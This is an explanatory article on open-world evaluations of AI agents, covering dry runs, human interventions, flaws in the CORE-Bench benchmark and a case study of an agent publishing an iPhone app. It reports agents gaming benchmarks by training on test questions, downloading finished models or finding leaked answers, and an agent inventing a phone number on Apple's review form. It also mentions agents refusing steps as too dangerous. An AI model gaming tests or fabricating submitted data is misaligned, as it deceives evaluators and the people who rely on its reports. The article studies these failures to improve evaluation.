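# Open-world evaluations of AI agents: dry runs and manual fixes during live testing

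## What an open-world evaluation is and how one is run

In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an AI agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and judge the result mainly by closely reviewing what the agent did. A task might be to publish an app, run a small shop or write a research paper. Evaluators often rehearse the test in dry runs, and they may step in manually during the real attempt, for instance to restart a crashed server. Standard tests of AI systems seldom allow dry runs or manual intervention.

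An agent here means a language model that runs in a loop with tools. If a user asks it to fix a bug, the agent opens a file, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, sometimes over thousands of steps. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and schedule. For example, the OpenClaw scaffold gives the model a browser and a command line, and prompts it at set intervals during a task that lasts for days.

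A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually graded automatically, that evaluators use to score many models in the same way. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real faults from public software projects, and an agent solves one if its change passes the project's tests. The score doesn't show how the agent reached its result. To see that, evaluators need the log, which records the agent's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking puzzles. The logs showed that in several failed attempts the agent had declined a key step as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. From the scores alone, these failures would have looked like a lack of skill.

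Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance a model is capable of. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a new prompt telling it to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting them. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of comparisons it won against human experts rose by five percentage points, with no change to the model itself.

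Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how reliably the best agents could succeed five times out of five, so the score partly measured the quality of the task descriptions.

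### Where the term comes from

Researchers ran open-world evaluations before the term existed. In 2025 Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop in its office, and in February 2026 Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced the name in an April 2026 essay, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, which surveyed ten examples. In May they published a longer academic paper under the same title. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author, said in Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that many teams had started at roughly the same time, which he took as a sign of pent-up demand for new methods.

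The essay also launched CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. CRUX began with 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry, who planned to publish a new open-world evaluation every one to two months. They wanted to fill a gap in earlier work. Almost every evaluation in their survey lacked at least one of four things: a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. CRUX asked an agent to publish an iPhone app in its first test. In its second, which it reported in August 2026, it gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers.

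### From question-and-answer tests to open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues place open-world evaluations at the far end of a range with roughly five levels. Labour per task and realism both increase toward that end.

| Level | Examples | What evaluators learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | MMLU, GPQA | Breadth of knowledge | Users rarely ask multiple-choice questions |
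| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard-Auto | Quality of a free reply | Exchanges are short |
| Agent benchmark, outcome only | SWE-bench, WebArena | Whether the agent completed a task | No view of how it did so |
| Agent benchmark with log analysis | Time Horizon, from the evaluation group METR | How agents succeed, fail or cheat | Tasks are set in advance, in a sandbox (a closed test environment) |
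| Open-world evaluation | The office shop, the C compiler | The best an agent can do on a long, messy task | Runs are hard to reproduce and cannot rank models |

The levels complement one another. An open-world evaluation may turn up a task that agents cannot yet do, and someone can then build a benchmark around it.

To say what belongs at the last level, Kapoor and colleagues ask five questions about a test:

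- Openness: does the agent deal with live users, services or platforms, or does it work in a sandbox?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another, or only minutes or hours?
- Number of tasks: are there few enough to inspect each one closely?
- Human intervention: may people help the agent past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test, or do they only set up the environment?
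- Method of evaluation: does the verdict rest mainly on in-depth analysis of logs, or on a single average over many runs?

No single feature decides whether an evaluation counts as open-world. The C compiler project ran in a sandbox and still counts. Human intervention, which looks like the most distinctive feature, is often absent. According to the survey's own table, people only set up the run in five of its ten evaluations. Not every real-world use of an agent qualifies, either. Anthropic used agents to find security holes in the Firefox browser in order to fix the browser, and Kapoor and colleagues would count such work only if somebody had documented the agent's role systematically and in public.

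GDPval shows why an evaluation has to be classified by its overall pattern of features. Its full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced professional seven hours each on average and several weeks for the longest. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work side by side, and each comparison takes more than an hour. Realistic tasks and slow expert judgement bring GDPval close to an open-world evaluation. It is otherwise a benchmark, because it has hundreds of tasks, the model gets the full context in one prompt and no help afterwards, the graders look at finished work and not at logs, and the result is a win rate.

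The same tasks become more like a benchmark when Artificial Analysis administers them. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs models on the tasks in a standard scaffold. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model attempts the 220 tasks once, and a panel of judges compares the results in pairs. These comparisons produce an Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess that combines many pairwise results into one number per model. An evaluator could instead turn a single task of several weeks from the set into an open-world evaluation by letting the agent work with a real client, helping it when a login fails and studying its log for days.

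### The stages of a run

Evaluators start by deciding what claim to test, including which ability the agent must show and what its success would imply. Often they want to find an upper bound, the best an agent can do with ample resources and help past incidental obstacles. In the app test, they cared more about Apple's submission process than about programming, so they asked for a simple app and measured success by whether it was published. The claim also determines which obstacles are incidental. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep out automated visitors, is incidental to publishing an app but central to a test of whether agents can get past such checks.

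The evaluators next set up the environment, which includes a computer for the agent, accounts and credentials, a budget of time and money, the scaffold, and a system that logs everything. They also write the agent's instructions, including what help it may ask for. CRUX tells its agents that they are in a test. Kapoor and colleagues feared that an agent without clear rules might not ask for help even when it was appropriate to ask, and so perform below its ability.

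Evaluators then rehearse the whole setup in a dry run. This can expose a missing permission, a bug in the scaffold, an instruction that rests on an unstated assumption, or a success criterion that does not fit the task. If the real task involves outsiders, the dry run may have to leave them out. CRUX held two dry runs before the app test and sent nothing to Apple's reviewers in either. Faults in the unrehearsed part of a task can only be found later.

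After repairs, and perhaps another rehearsal, the evaluators begin the main run, whose outcome they will report. Someone has to monitor it because an agent can stall without sending a message; in the app test, the team checked once a day. A manual intervention starts when the agent asks for help or a person notices a problem. The evaluators then have to judge the cause. The obstacle is incidental if a platform's rules or a broken server blocked the agent, but if the agent lost something it already had, the help was avoidable and counts against it. The evaluators record when, why and how they intervened.

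Evaluators then analyse the logs. In an overview of agent evaluation, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluators must examine everything an agent does, because an agent with tools may reach the right result by a shortcut. The CRUX team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of its second test, according to its own summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). Logs from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for anyone to read in full, so evaluators also search them with automated scanners. The final report gives the outcome, the interventions and the cost, and ideally comes with the logs.

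### Three kinds of repair

Evaluators may fix the setup between a dry run and the main run, help the agent during the main run, or change the task or its success criterion partway through the main run. These changes do not all affect the result in the same way. The second CRUX test had all three, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe each one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

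In pilot runs, the agents settled on a research approach too quickly. Before the main runs, the team therefore added a rule that an agent could not start writing its paper in the first 48 hours unless a subagent (a helper that the main agent can call on) rated its exploration as sufficient. With a fix like this, the evaluation tests the model together with the improved setup, but the agent remains just as independent in the main run. The risk is tuning the setup to one task until little of the difficulty remains. Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid this by accepting only changes that would suit machine-learning research in general.

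Help during the main run changes the agent's situation but not the task. A bug in OpenClaw affected Anthropic's reasoning models, and the team patched it by hand after the runs had started. The repair was technically the same as one made after a dry run, but the agent had already done some of its work under the faulty setup and did not get past the fault on its own, so readers need to know about the patch. The team also found the first versions of the papers inscrutable and asked the agents to rewrite them more accessibly. That help is closer to the ability being tested, because clear writing is part of a researcher's job. If the rewritten papers had been good, the team would have deserved some of the credit for requesting the rewrite.

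A change to the task or the criterion changes what the run measures. The agents originally had 120 hours. By the end of that time they had submitted drafts, a self-review of "Weak Reject" and a list of what they would do with more time. The team gave them another 24 hours to find the upper bound on their performance, so the result applies to six days of work rather than five. Human reviewers rejected both papers, and the extension strengthens this negative finding because the agents fell short even with extra time. If the agents had succeeded, the evaluators could have claimed that success only for the longer limit. Kirgis and colleagues list the patch, the extension and the rewrite together as three interventions, so the number of interventions is a poor guide to how much each one affects the verdict.

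## The argument for repairing a test while it runs

Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluators can repair an open-world evaluation while it is running, whereas a benchmark is hard to repair once people rely on its scores. Suppose someone reads the logs of a benchmark run and finds that the grading script rejects correct answers. The maintainers can correct the script, but that creates a new version of the test, and all the published scores come from the old one. To compare last year's models with this year's, they have to run last year's models again. If that costs too much, or if a developer has withdrawn its model, they lose the comparison. A new version can also take months to release.

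Evaluators who run one long task have no series of past scores to keep comparable. When a dry run shows that the agent lacks a permission, they grant it and do another dry run. When the agent's software crashes during the main run, they restart it and record the restart.

In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues consider the objection that benchmark developers can hold dry runs too. They reply that many faults stay hidden until a more capable model finds a shortcut or an edge case that nobody foresaw. By then the benchmark has been in use for a year or two, and fixing it breaks the comparison it exists to provide. An open-world evaluation largely avoids this problem because evaluators can rehearse with the agent they are about to test, so any fault that the agent is strong enough to run into may appear in the rehearsal.

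### A benchmark whose faults strong agents exposed

The history of CORE-Bench supports most of this reply. The benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. In its hardest version, the agent gets the paper's code and data, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the output. The best agents scored about 20% when researchers created the benchmark.

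The maintainers of CORE-Bench first reported a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, where it scored 78%, and pointed out grading errors. The maintainers checked the agent's answers by hand, marked eight more tasks as correct and removed one that depended on a dead web link, which raised the score to 95%. They announced the result in December 2025 in a post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. One grading error came from their trial runs. They had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three were identical, the range had no width, and the script rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error.

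In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then audited the whole benchmark. They used a language model to flag suspicious passages in the logs, and people checked every flagged task and every failure. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 tasks had some fault. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten new ones, and published the final 39 as version 1.1.

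Weaker agents had never revealed some of the faults because they often failed early, when they could not install compatible versions of the software. They seldom got far enough to take a shortcut or to give a correct answer that the script would reject. One task asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which a common plotting program assigns colours. In another, the answer varied from run to run, although the three original rehearsals had all given the same one. The researchers discovered this by running the code twice more after several agents failed the task without making any visible mistake.

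Even dry runs with strong agents miss some faults. Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of tasks, mostly from other scientific fields, and held dry runs with strong agents from the start. They then removed 12 of the 30 tasks, edited eight and added six. When they ran 12 more agents, they found enough further errors to drop another five tasks, which left 19. Dry runs are therefore useful to benchmark developers, but some faults appear only in particular runs, however capable the agent is. This also limits what open-world evaluators can expect from dry runs. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, two independent dry runs will miss it 81% of the time.

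The repairs made old scores hard to interpret, as the argument predicts. These are the published scores of a single model, Opus 4.5:

| Version of CORE-Bench | In the CORE-Agent scaffold | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks and grading | 42% | 78% |
| After corrections to nine tasks, December 2025 | Not reported | 95% |
| Version 1.1, June 2026 | 82% | 90% |

Changes in settings and the ten new tasks may each explain part of the differences. Opus 4.1, which had held the top score in CORE-Agent at 51%, is not among the 20 agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested on version 1.1. Nobody can tell from the published results how much of the progress since Opus 4.1 came from better models and how much came from corrections to the test.

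### How benchmarks overstate ability

Repair matters because benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because automatic grading requires an exact definition of success, and a company can use the same definition to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a program rewards the successful ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for evaluating agents, is also a platform for this kind of training. Even if the test questions stay secret, the training tasks may closely resemble them. The model then improves on tasks of that form, but may improve much less on work for which nobody can define success so exactly.

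Test answers can also leak to agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and used a language model to search many of the logs. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer online. They also found real test examples in the prompt of a scaffold for an airline customer-service benchmark. They had to discard the results of those runs, which they had already paid for.

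Agents can also cheat more directly. *PostTrainBench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours on one powerful graphics chip to improve a small language model. Some agents trained the model on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training their own.

Work that people would reject can also pass automatic tests. In 2025 METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source software projects. Human maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve each one. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the projects. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and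 one did not fully resolve the issue.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a submission that had passed, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole job. The figure is rough, since METR's researchers made the estimate themselves and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

A larger study removed some of these weaknesses. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. People had checked this version of the benchmark for faulty tasks, and most of the changes had passed its automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted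 only 68% of the human-written changes. METR counted that rate as 100%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic score. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. They rejected some for bad style, but others broke other code or left the original problem unsolved. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. METR found weak signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than the automatic score, but that result depended on which models it included.

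METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises. METR expects that better prompting and elicitation could solve many of the problems. The agents delivered less finished work than the automatic score suggested, but they might have delivered more after a round of comments. An evaluator studying one long task can give the agent such comments and see how it responds.

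### How benchmarks understate ability

Scores can be too low because incidental obstacles stop the agent, such as a CAPTCHA or a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time). On three benchmarks, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found at least one barrier of this kind, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. An agent may hit a barrier and then fail for another reason, so a helper might not have rescued all of these tasks.

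Instructions can also hide an agent's ability. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed it so cautiously that they gave no answer even when they had found the right information.

Small budgets have a similar effect. A benchmark's limit on time or money per attempt applies to every task and every model, so developers keep it low. On CORE-Bench version 1.1, agents in Claude Code had 45 minutes per task. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 found a bug, fixed it and computed the correct value, but time ran out before the system collected the answer, so the run counted as a failure. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues left Opus 4.1 out of a web-browsing benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000, roughly what Carlini spent on a single project, the C compiler.

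Benchmark developers can remove some obstacles by building a sandbox without CAPTCHAs or rate limits, but they have to know about the obstacles in advance, and removing them makes the sandbox less like the real task. Kapoor and colleagues argue that as sandboxes become more elaborate, using the real environment can be cheaper than imitating it.

### One task, two success rates

A simple calculation shows how much incidental obstacles can matter. Imagine an agent that has to file an application on a website. It can do the core task, which is to prepare a correct application, with probability 0.8. On the way it meets a CAPTCHA, a rate limit and a pop-up window that its browser tool handles badly. It gets past each of them with probability 0.7. If the four events are independent, its chance of finishing alone is

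0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.8 × 0.343 ≈ 0.27.

If a person clears all three obstacles by hand, the agent's chance of finishing the job is 0.8. The lower figure is how often the same agent will finish alone under present conditions, and the higher one is how often it would finish if these obstacles were gone.

A forecaster mainly needs the 0.8, because incidental obstacles can disappear quickly. The website might add a login for agents, or a programmer might fix the browser tool. If the agent's chance of passing each obstacle rose from 0.7 to 0.9, its unaided success would rise from 0.27 to 0.58 even if its core ability stayed the same. Someone who had seen only the 0.27 would not expect that increase. To estimate when unaided use will become practical, the forecaster also needs the 0.27 and some idea of how fast the obstacles are disappearing.

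For a buyer who wants to leave the agent unattended, the relevant success rate is 0.27. If an employee can step in, the buyer can expect a rate of 0.8 but has to pay for the employee's time. Each obstacle stops the agent in 30% of cases, so an attempt needs 0.9 interventions on average, and about two attempts in three need at least one. A report that gives only the assisted success rate leaves out this cost.

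The success rate that matters to a regulator depends on the danger. For spam, it is 0.8, because a spammer can pay someone to solve CAPTCHAs. A spammer can also retry, and even at 0.27 per attempt, ten independent attempts produce at least one success about 96% of the time. If the regulator is deciding whether a public office may let agents file applications without supervision, 0.27 matters more. What happens in the other 73% of cases matters too, because an agent that stops and reports a problem is much less harmful than one that files a false application.

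The calculation assumes that the agent's failures at the three obstacles are independent and that the obstacles are incidental to the ability being tested. If a single weakness caused all three failures, the agent would clear either all of the obstacles or none, and its unaided success rate would be 0.56. The second assumption fails if the evaluators also want to know whether the agent can operate a normal website, because the pop-up window is then part of the test. They should clear only the other two obstacles, which makes the correct assisted success rate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Reporting 0.8 would give the agent credit for the helper's work.

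Obstacles can even reverse a ranking. A second agent might do the core task with probability 0.6 but clear each obstacle with probability 0.95. Without help, it would succeed 51% of the time, nearly twice as often as the first agent, although it is worse at preparing applications. A benchmark based on unaided runs would therefore rank it higher, which would be right for a buyer who wants unattended work today but misleading for someone who wants to know which model prepares better applications.

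### What benchmarks still do better

Evaluators don't know the 0.8 or the 0.7 in advance and have to estimate them from repeated attempts, which cost much less on benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues completed 21,730 rollouts, or separate attempts by an agent at a task, for about $40,000, less than two dollars each. The same sum would pay for about 40 open-world runs at the $1,000 that the app test cost, or two at the price of the C compiler. One or two runs can show that a result is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens.

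This scale lets evaluators rank models and compare settings. For example, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found that more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. With one run of each, they could not have distinguished such an effect from luck. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations are unsuitable for ranking, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents.

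Repeated runs also show how reliable agents are. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each on CORE-Bench version 1.1 and asked each agent after every task how confident it was. The agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This matters to a company that plans to have people check only the answers an agent is unsure about.

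Fixed tasks also let researchers track change over several years. An open-world task is harder to repeat fairly, because new solutions and hints appear online and platforms change their rules. An agent that succeeds next year may be more capable, or it may have found a guide that didn't exist this year.

Benchmarks lose some of these advantages when models score near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, making it hard to tell models apart. Older benchmarks were more often saturated. On CORE-Bench version 1.1, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%, a difference of one task out of 39. The benchmark was still useful for comparing agents on other measures, such as cost. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the accuracy of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort for roughly 60% less money.

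Comparisons between models also depend on the scaffold. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, but only 51% in CORE-Agent. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in an earlier version of Codex CLI than in a later one. Benchmark scores can therefore stop being comparable over time even if the tasks don't change.

### Benchmarks that allow repairs and help

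Benchmark maintainers can also act faster than the repair argument suggests. CORE-Bench's maintainers spent three days checking Carlini's results and correcting the nine tasks, though the full audit and the new version took about another six months. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI discuss how AI can speed up benchmark development. Faster development would weaken the repair argument's point about delay. It would not remove the need to rerun old models, although automation could make reruns cheaper when the models are still available.

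Benchmark runs can also involve human help. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, that benchmark's rules permit no human interaction. Yet in April 2026 its leaderboard gained entries for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 labeled "Reprompted", in which a person told the agent to continue each time it stopped before its ten hours were over. GPT-5.5 also has an unassisted entry, so readers can compare the two scores.

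Whether an early stop is an incidental obstacle depends on the claim being tested. The prompt to continue removes a distraction if the claim is about how well a model can train other models. But if the claim is that the model can manage a ten-hour project alone, knowing when to keep working is part of the ability, and the help is avoidable. The leaderboard can accommodate both readings because the help is simple. A person gives the same kind of instruction under the same condition every time, and a short program could do it instead. Benchmarks can allow such help and keep their results comparable if they label it. Help that requires judgement, such as deciding whether a missing password is the agent's fault or the evaluator's, would be hard to standardise.

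Nadgir and colleagues studied this less predictable kind of help in an experiment alongside their benchmark. Five researchers reproduced results from 20 real papers in 50 sessions, 25 with an agent and 25 without. The agent had instructions to stop and ask after two or three failed attempts at the same error. It finished 19 of its sessions without help beyond the initial setup. In the other six, human help ranged from a small suggestion to a complete redirection of the work. Sessions without an agent lasted about twice as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit.

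The five researchers also wrote the study and knew when they were using an agent, which may have influenced the result. The experiment measured time and recovery from problems but did not establish whether the reproduced results were correct. It did give the researchers a direct record of how often an agent needed help and what kind of help, which the CORE-Bench accuracy score could not provide.

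## First case: an agent publishes an iPhone app

In early 2026 the CRUX team had an agent build a breathing-exercise app and get it through Apple's review and into the App Store. The agent succeeded, at a cost of about $1,000. People intervened five times, and Kapoor and colleagues hold the agent responsible for one of these. The count of one depends on what counts as the agent's fault, and it leaves out a phone number the agent made up, which nobody noticed during the run.

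### The task and the setup

Before Apple publishes an app, its developer must complete several steps that have little to do with programming. The developer signs the app with a digital certificate that identifies the developer, and adds a provisioning profile, a file that specifies where the app may run and which Apple services it may use. The developer also prepares screenshots and a description, puts a privacy policy on a public web page, answers compliance questionnaires and submits the app for review. If a reviewer objects, the developer has to fix the problem and resubmit.

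The agent had to do all of this except the steps that Apple's policies require a person to take. The team set up the developer account in advance and had to approve the public release. It also supplied a virtual Mac (a simulated computer), a Gmail account for writing to Apple, and an account on GitHub, a site that stores code and can host simple web pages. On the virtual Mac, the agent had administrator rights and could see the screen and control the mouse and keyboard.

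The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, with a setting that lets the model decide how long to reason. The team accepted OpenClaw's known security risks because it wanted to find out what was possible. It kept nearly all of OpenClaw's default settings so that the result would reflect what an ordinary user could expect. The main change was to add a subagent that checked the main agent's output and woke it every five minutes to look for news from Apple. OpenClaw normally wakes the model every 30 minutes during a long task.

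The team checked whether the app appeared in the App Store and counted manual interventions, separating unavoidable ones from those that reflected a limitation of the agent. Under the instructions, unnecessary requests for human input would count against the agent, but it could hand over some obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, without penalty.

The team's choice of a simple app also made the submission easier. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) identifies the app as Breathe Easy. Its App Store page describes breathing sessions of one to ten minutes that work offline, need no account and collect no data. Such an app raises few privacy questions. Apps that let users post content require more work, because Apple expects their developers to remove posts that break its rules and may demand a plan for doing so. The CRUX result therefore applies to apps that are easier to get through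 Apple's process.

### What the dry runs covered

In the two dry runs, the agent used the command line to write the code, build the app and prepare it for submission. It used the browser to log in to App Store Connect, Apple's website for managing apps, retrieve certificates and fill in forms. Some commands hung because macOS was waiting for someone to grant permission. The agent took a screenshot, found the dialog and clicked "Allow" with a simulated mouse, which showed the team that it could handle ordinary dialogs without help.

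The team stopped the dry runs before the agent submitted anything, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers with test apps. Setting up the environment, which included configuring the virtual Mac, logging and accounts, took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model usage fees. Kapoor and colleagues give no separate figure for the dry runs.

The team reports that the dry runs uncovered many problems with the scaffold, which it fixed before the main run. Neither the essay nor the longer paper lists these problems, so a reader would have to look for them in the agent's logs, which the team has released through the CRUX website. The omission matters because the team presents the result as typical of OpenClaw's default behaviour. That description is fair if the team fixed only mistakes in its own setup. But if it fixed faults that every new user of OpenClaw would meet, an ordinary user should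 expect more trouble than the main run suggests.

The dry runs covered the part of the task with the most steps, but the agent's one avoidable failure came later, while it was monitoring Apple's review of the submitted app. It could not find the login details that the team had given it. Building and submitting the app took about 45 minutes in the main run, but the agent then had to keep track of information during a ten-day wait for Apple.

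The team could have rehearsed the wait without involving Apple's reviewers, for example by building a dummy status page that showed "waiting for review" for two or three days and having the agent check it. This would have cost a few hundred dollars at the main run's rates. It would almost certainly have revealed how expensive the checks were, but it might still have missed the lost login details if that failure happens only occasionally.

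### Five interventions

In the main run, the agent built the app, published the privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app without any objection from a reviewer. Because no reviewer objected, the run provides no evidence of how the agent would handle a rejection, which is a common part of the process for human developers. People stepped in for the following reasons:

| What happened | What a person did | How Kapoor and colleagues classed it |
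|---|---|---|
| Apple's software blocked simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | Dealt with the dialog, for example to approve a login | Required by Apple |
| The agent needed a login to the Apple developer account | Logged in | Required by Apple |
| The app was ready for release | Approved the release | Required by Apple |
| OpenClaw's background program crashed | Restarted it | Infrastructure fault |
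| The agent could not find its login details | Suggested that it reuse the details it already had | Avoidable |

The first four rows are based on a footnote in the essay. The longer paper gives only three causes for the same four interventions and does not list the login separately. The blocked clicks mostly concerned two-factor authentication, in which a person confirms a login through a second step. The agent had clicked through ordinary permission dialogs in the dry runs, but Apple requires a human to click here. Apple deliberately ignores simulated clicks because otherwise any malicious program on the computer could approve its own login.

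The lost login details are harder to classify. The agent was stuck and asked for help, and a team member suggested that it reuse the details it already had and deal with the two-factor prompt. The agent searched its memory for the details but did not try to log in. Instead it found a key for App Store Connect still in the hidden folder where it belonged. A program can use such a key to query Apple's system without logging in as a person, so the agent used it to resume monitoring.

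Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the agent knew how to get access but had lost track of information during a long task. They still count the intervention as avoidable because the agent had everything it needed. Apple already had the app, so the review would probably have continued without the agent, but the agent might not have learned of the decision or asked for permission to release the app.

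### Other ways to count

The published total of one avoidable intervention depends on two decisions that a reader could reasonably make differently. The first was to treat the crash as an infrastructure fault, which Kapoor and colleagues say was a judgement call. A stricter rule would count the crash against the agent system, because OpenClaw is part of that system and the agent cannot work without it.

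The second decision concerns the login details. Under a looser rule, the team member's message would count as only a prompt, because it contained no new information and the agent solved the problem in a way the team member had not suggested.

| Rule | Avoidable interventions | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 | Login details |
| Crash counts against the agent system | 2 | Login details, crash |
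| Message about the login details counts as a prompt, not help | 0 | None |
| Both changes together | 1 | Crash |

The looser rule is hard to defend. The agent stopped and asked for help, then continued after the evaluators replied, so they couldn't learn whether it could have recovered alone.

The stricter rule is better for at least some claims. If the question is whether a model like Claude Opus 4.6 can handle Apple's process at all, the crash is incidental, because a small program could restart OpenClaw automatically. But the team also wanted to show what an ordinary user of OpenClaw could expect, and that user would have to restart it too, so two avoidable interventions is the better count for that purpose.

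Whichever of these rules is used, a person had to intervene five times in about ten days, so no one could have left the agent completely alone. But a rule that gave a count of zero would have let the team announce that the agent needed no help beyond what Apple's rules and a software crash made necessary, which would have overstated how well the agent kept track of its own information.

### The invented phone number

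Apple asks for a phone number on its review form. The agent had none, and instead of asking the team for one, it entered a plausible number from a range reserved for fiction. It could have asked, since it requested the team's help with its login details in the same run. Apple still approved the app.

The team did not notice this during the run. Its daily checks were meant to detect whether the agent had stalled, and inventing an answer did not make it stall. The team found the number later while reviewing the logs and decided to add automated monitoring to future tests.

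The intervention count is a poor measure of this kind of failure. If the agent had asked for a real number instead of inventing one, the count would have risen from five to six, even though the request would have been proper. In the essay's summary, Kapoor and colleagues therefore report two errors, only one of which required an intervention. They suspect that their own instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that unnecessary requests would count against it.

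They could have reduced that pressure by adding personal details to the list of things the agent could freely ask for, which already included CAPTCHAs. They could also have supplied a phone number along with the email account. A dry run that reached every field of the review form and stopped before the final button might have revealed the missing number. The published accounts mention that the agent filled in forms during the dry runs, but not whether it reached this one.

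Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that sometimes asks for information and sometimes invents it is hard to supervise, because people cannot predict which it will do. The consequences were small in this run, but the same behaviour could do serious harm on a tax return or a medical form. A test that recorded only the final outcome would count the run as a success.

### What Apple's approval means

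The finished app, Breathe Easy, works but has visible faults. Its sound switch does nothing, though the agent apparently listed the sound setting in the app's *Privacy Policy* among the preferences that the app saves on the phone. The screenshot the agent made for the store page has obvious formatting errors. Apple's reviewers approved the app with these faults.

App Store approval is generally a low bar, since most submissions pass. According to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026), Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over two million, or about 22%. The rejections included more than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. The rejection rate for new apps alone may be quite different, because the 9.1 million submissions include both new apps and updates.

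The approval supports the claim the team set out to test, because the team had defined success as publication, but it provides little evidence that the agent can make an app people want. MWM's *Breathe Easy*, a page of app-market data, lists no downloads, though such figures are often estimates. A company that wanted to know whether an agent could replace its app developers would need a different criterion, such as a code review by experienced programmers or the number of users who keep the app after a month.

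### What the run cost

The agent spent about $25 on building and submitting the app and about $975 on checking whether Apple had reviewed it. A check every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, or 2,880 in ten days if the agent never missed one. The average cost per check was therefore

$975 ÷ 2,880 ≈ $0.34.

At OpenClaw's default interval of 30 minutes, the agent would have made 480 checks. At the same price per check, they would have cost about $160 and the whole project less than $200.

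Monitoring cost $35 an hour at first, because the agent processed its whole context (the text of everything it had done so far) each time it woke up. Partway through the wait, without any instruction to save money, it began handing the checks to subagents, which did not need all of that text, and keeping shorter daily memory files. The cost fell to $3 an hour.

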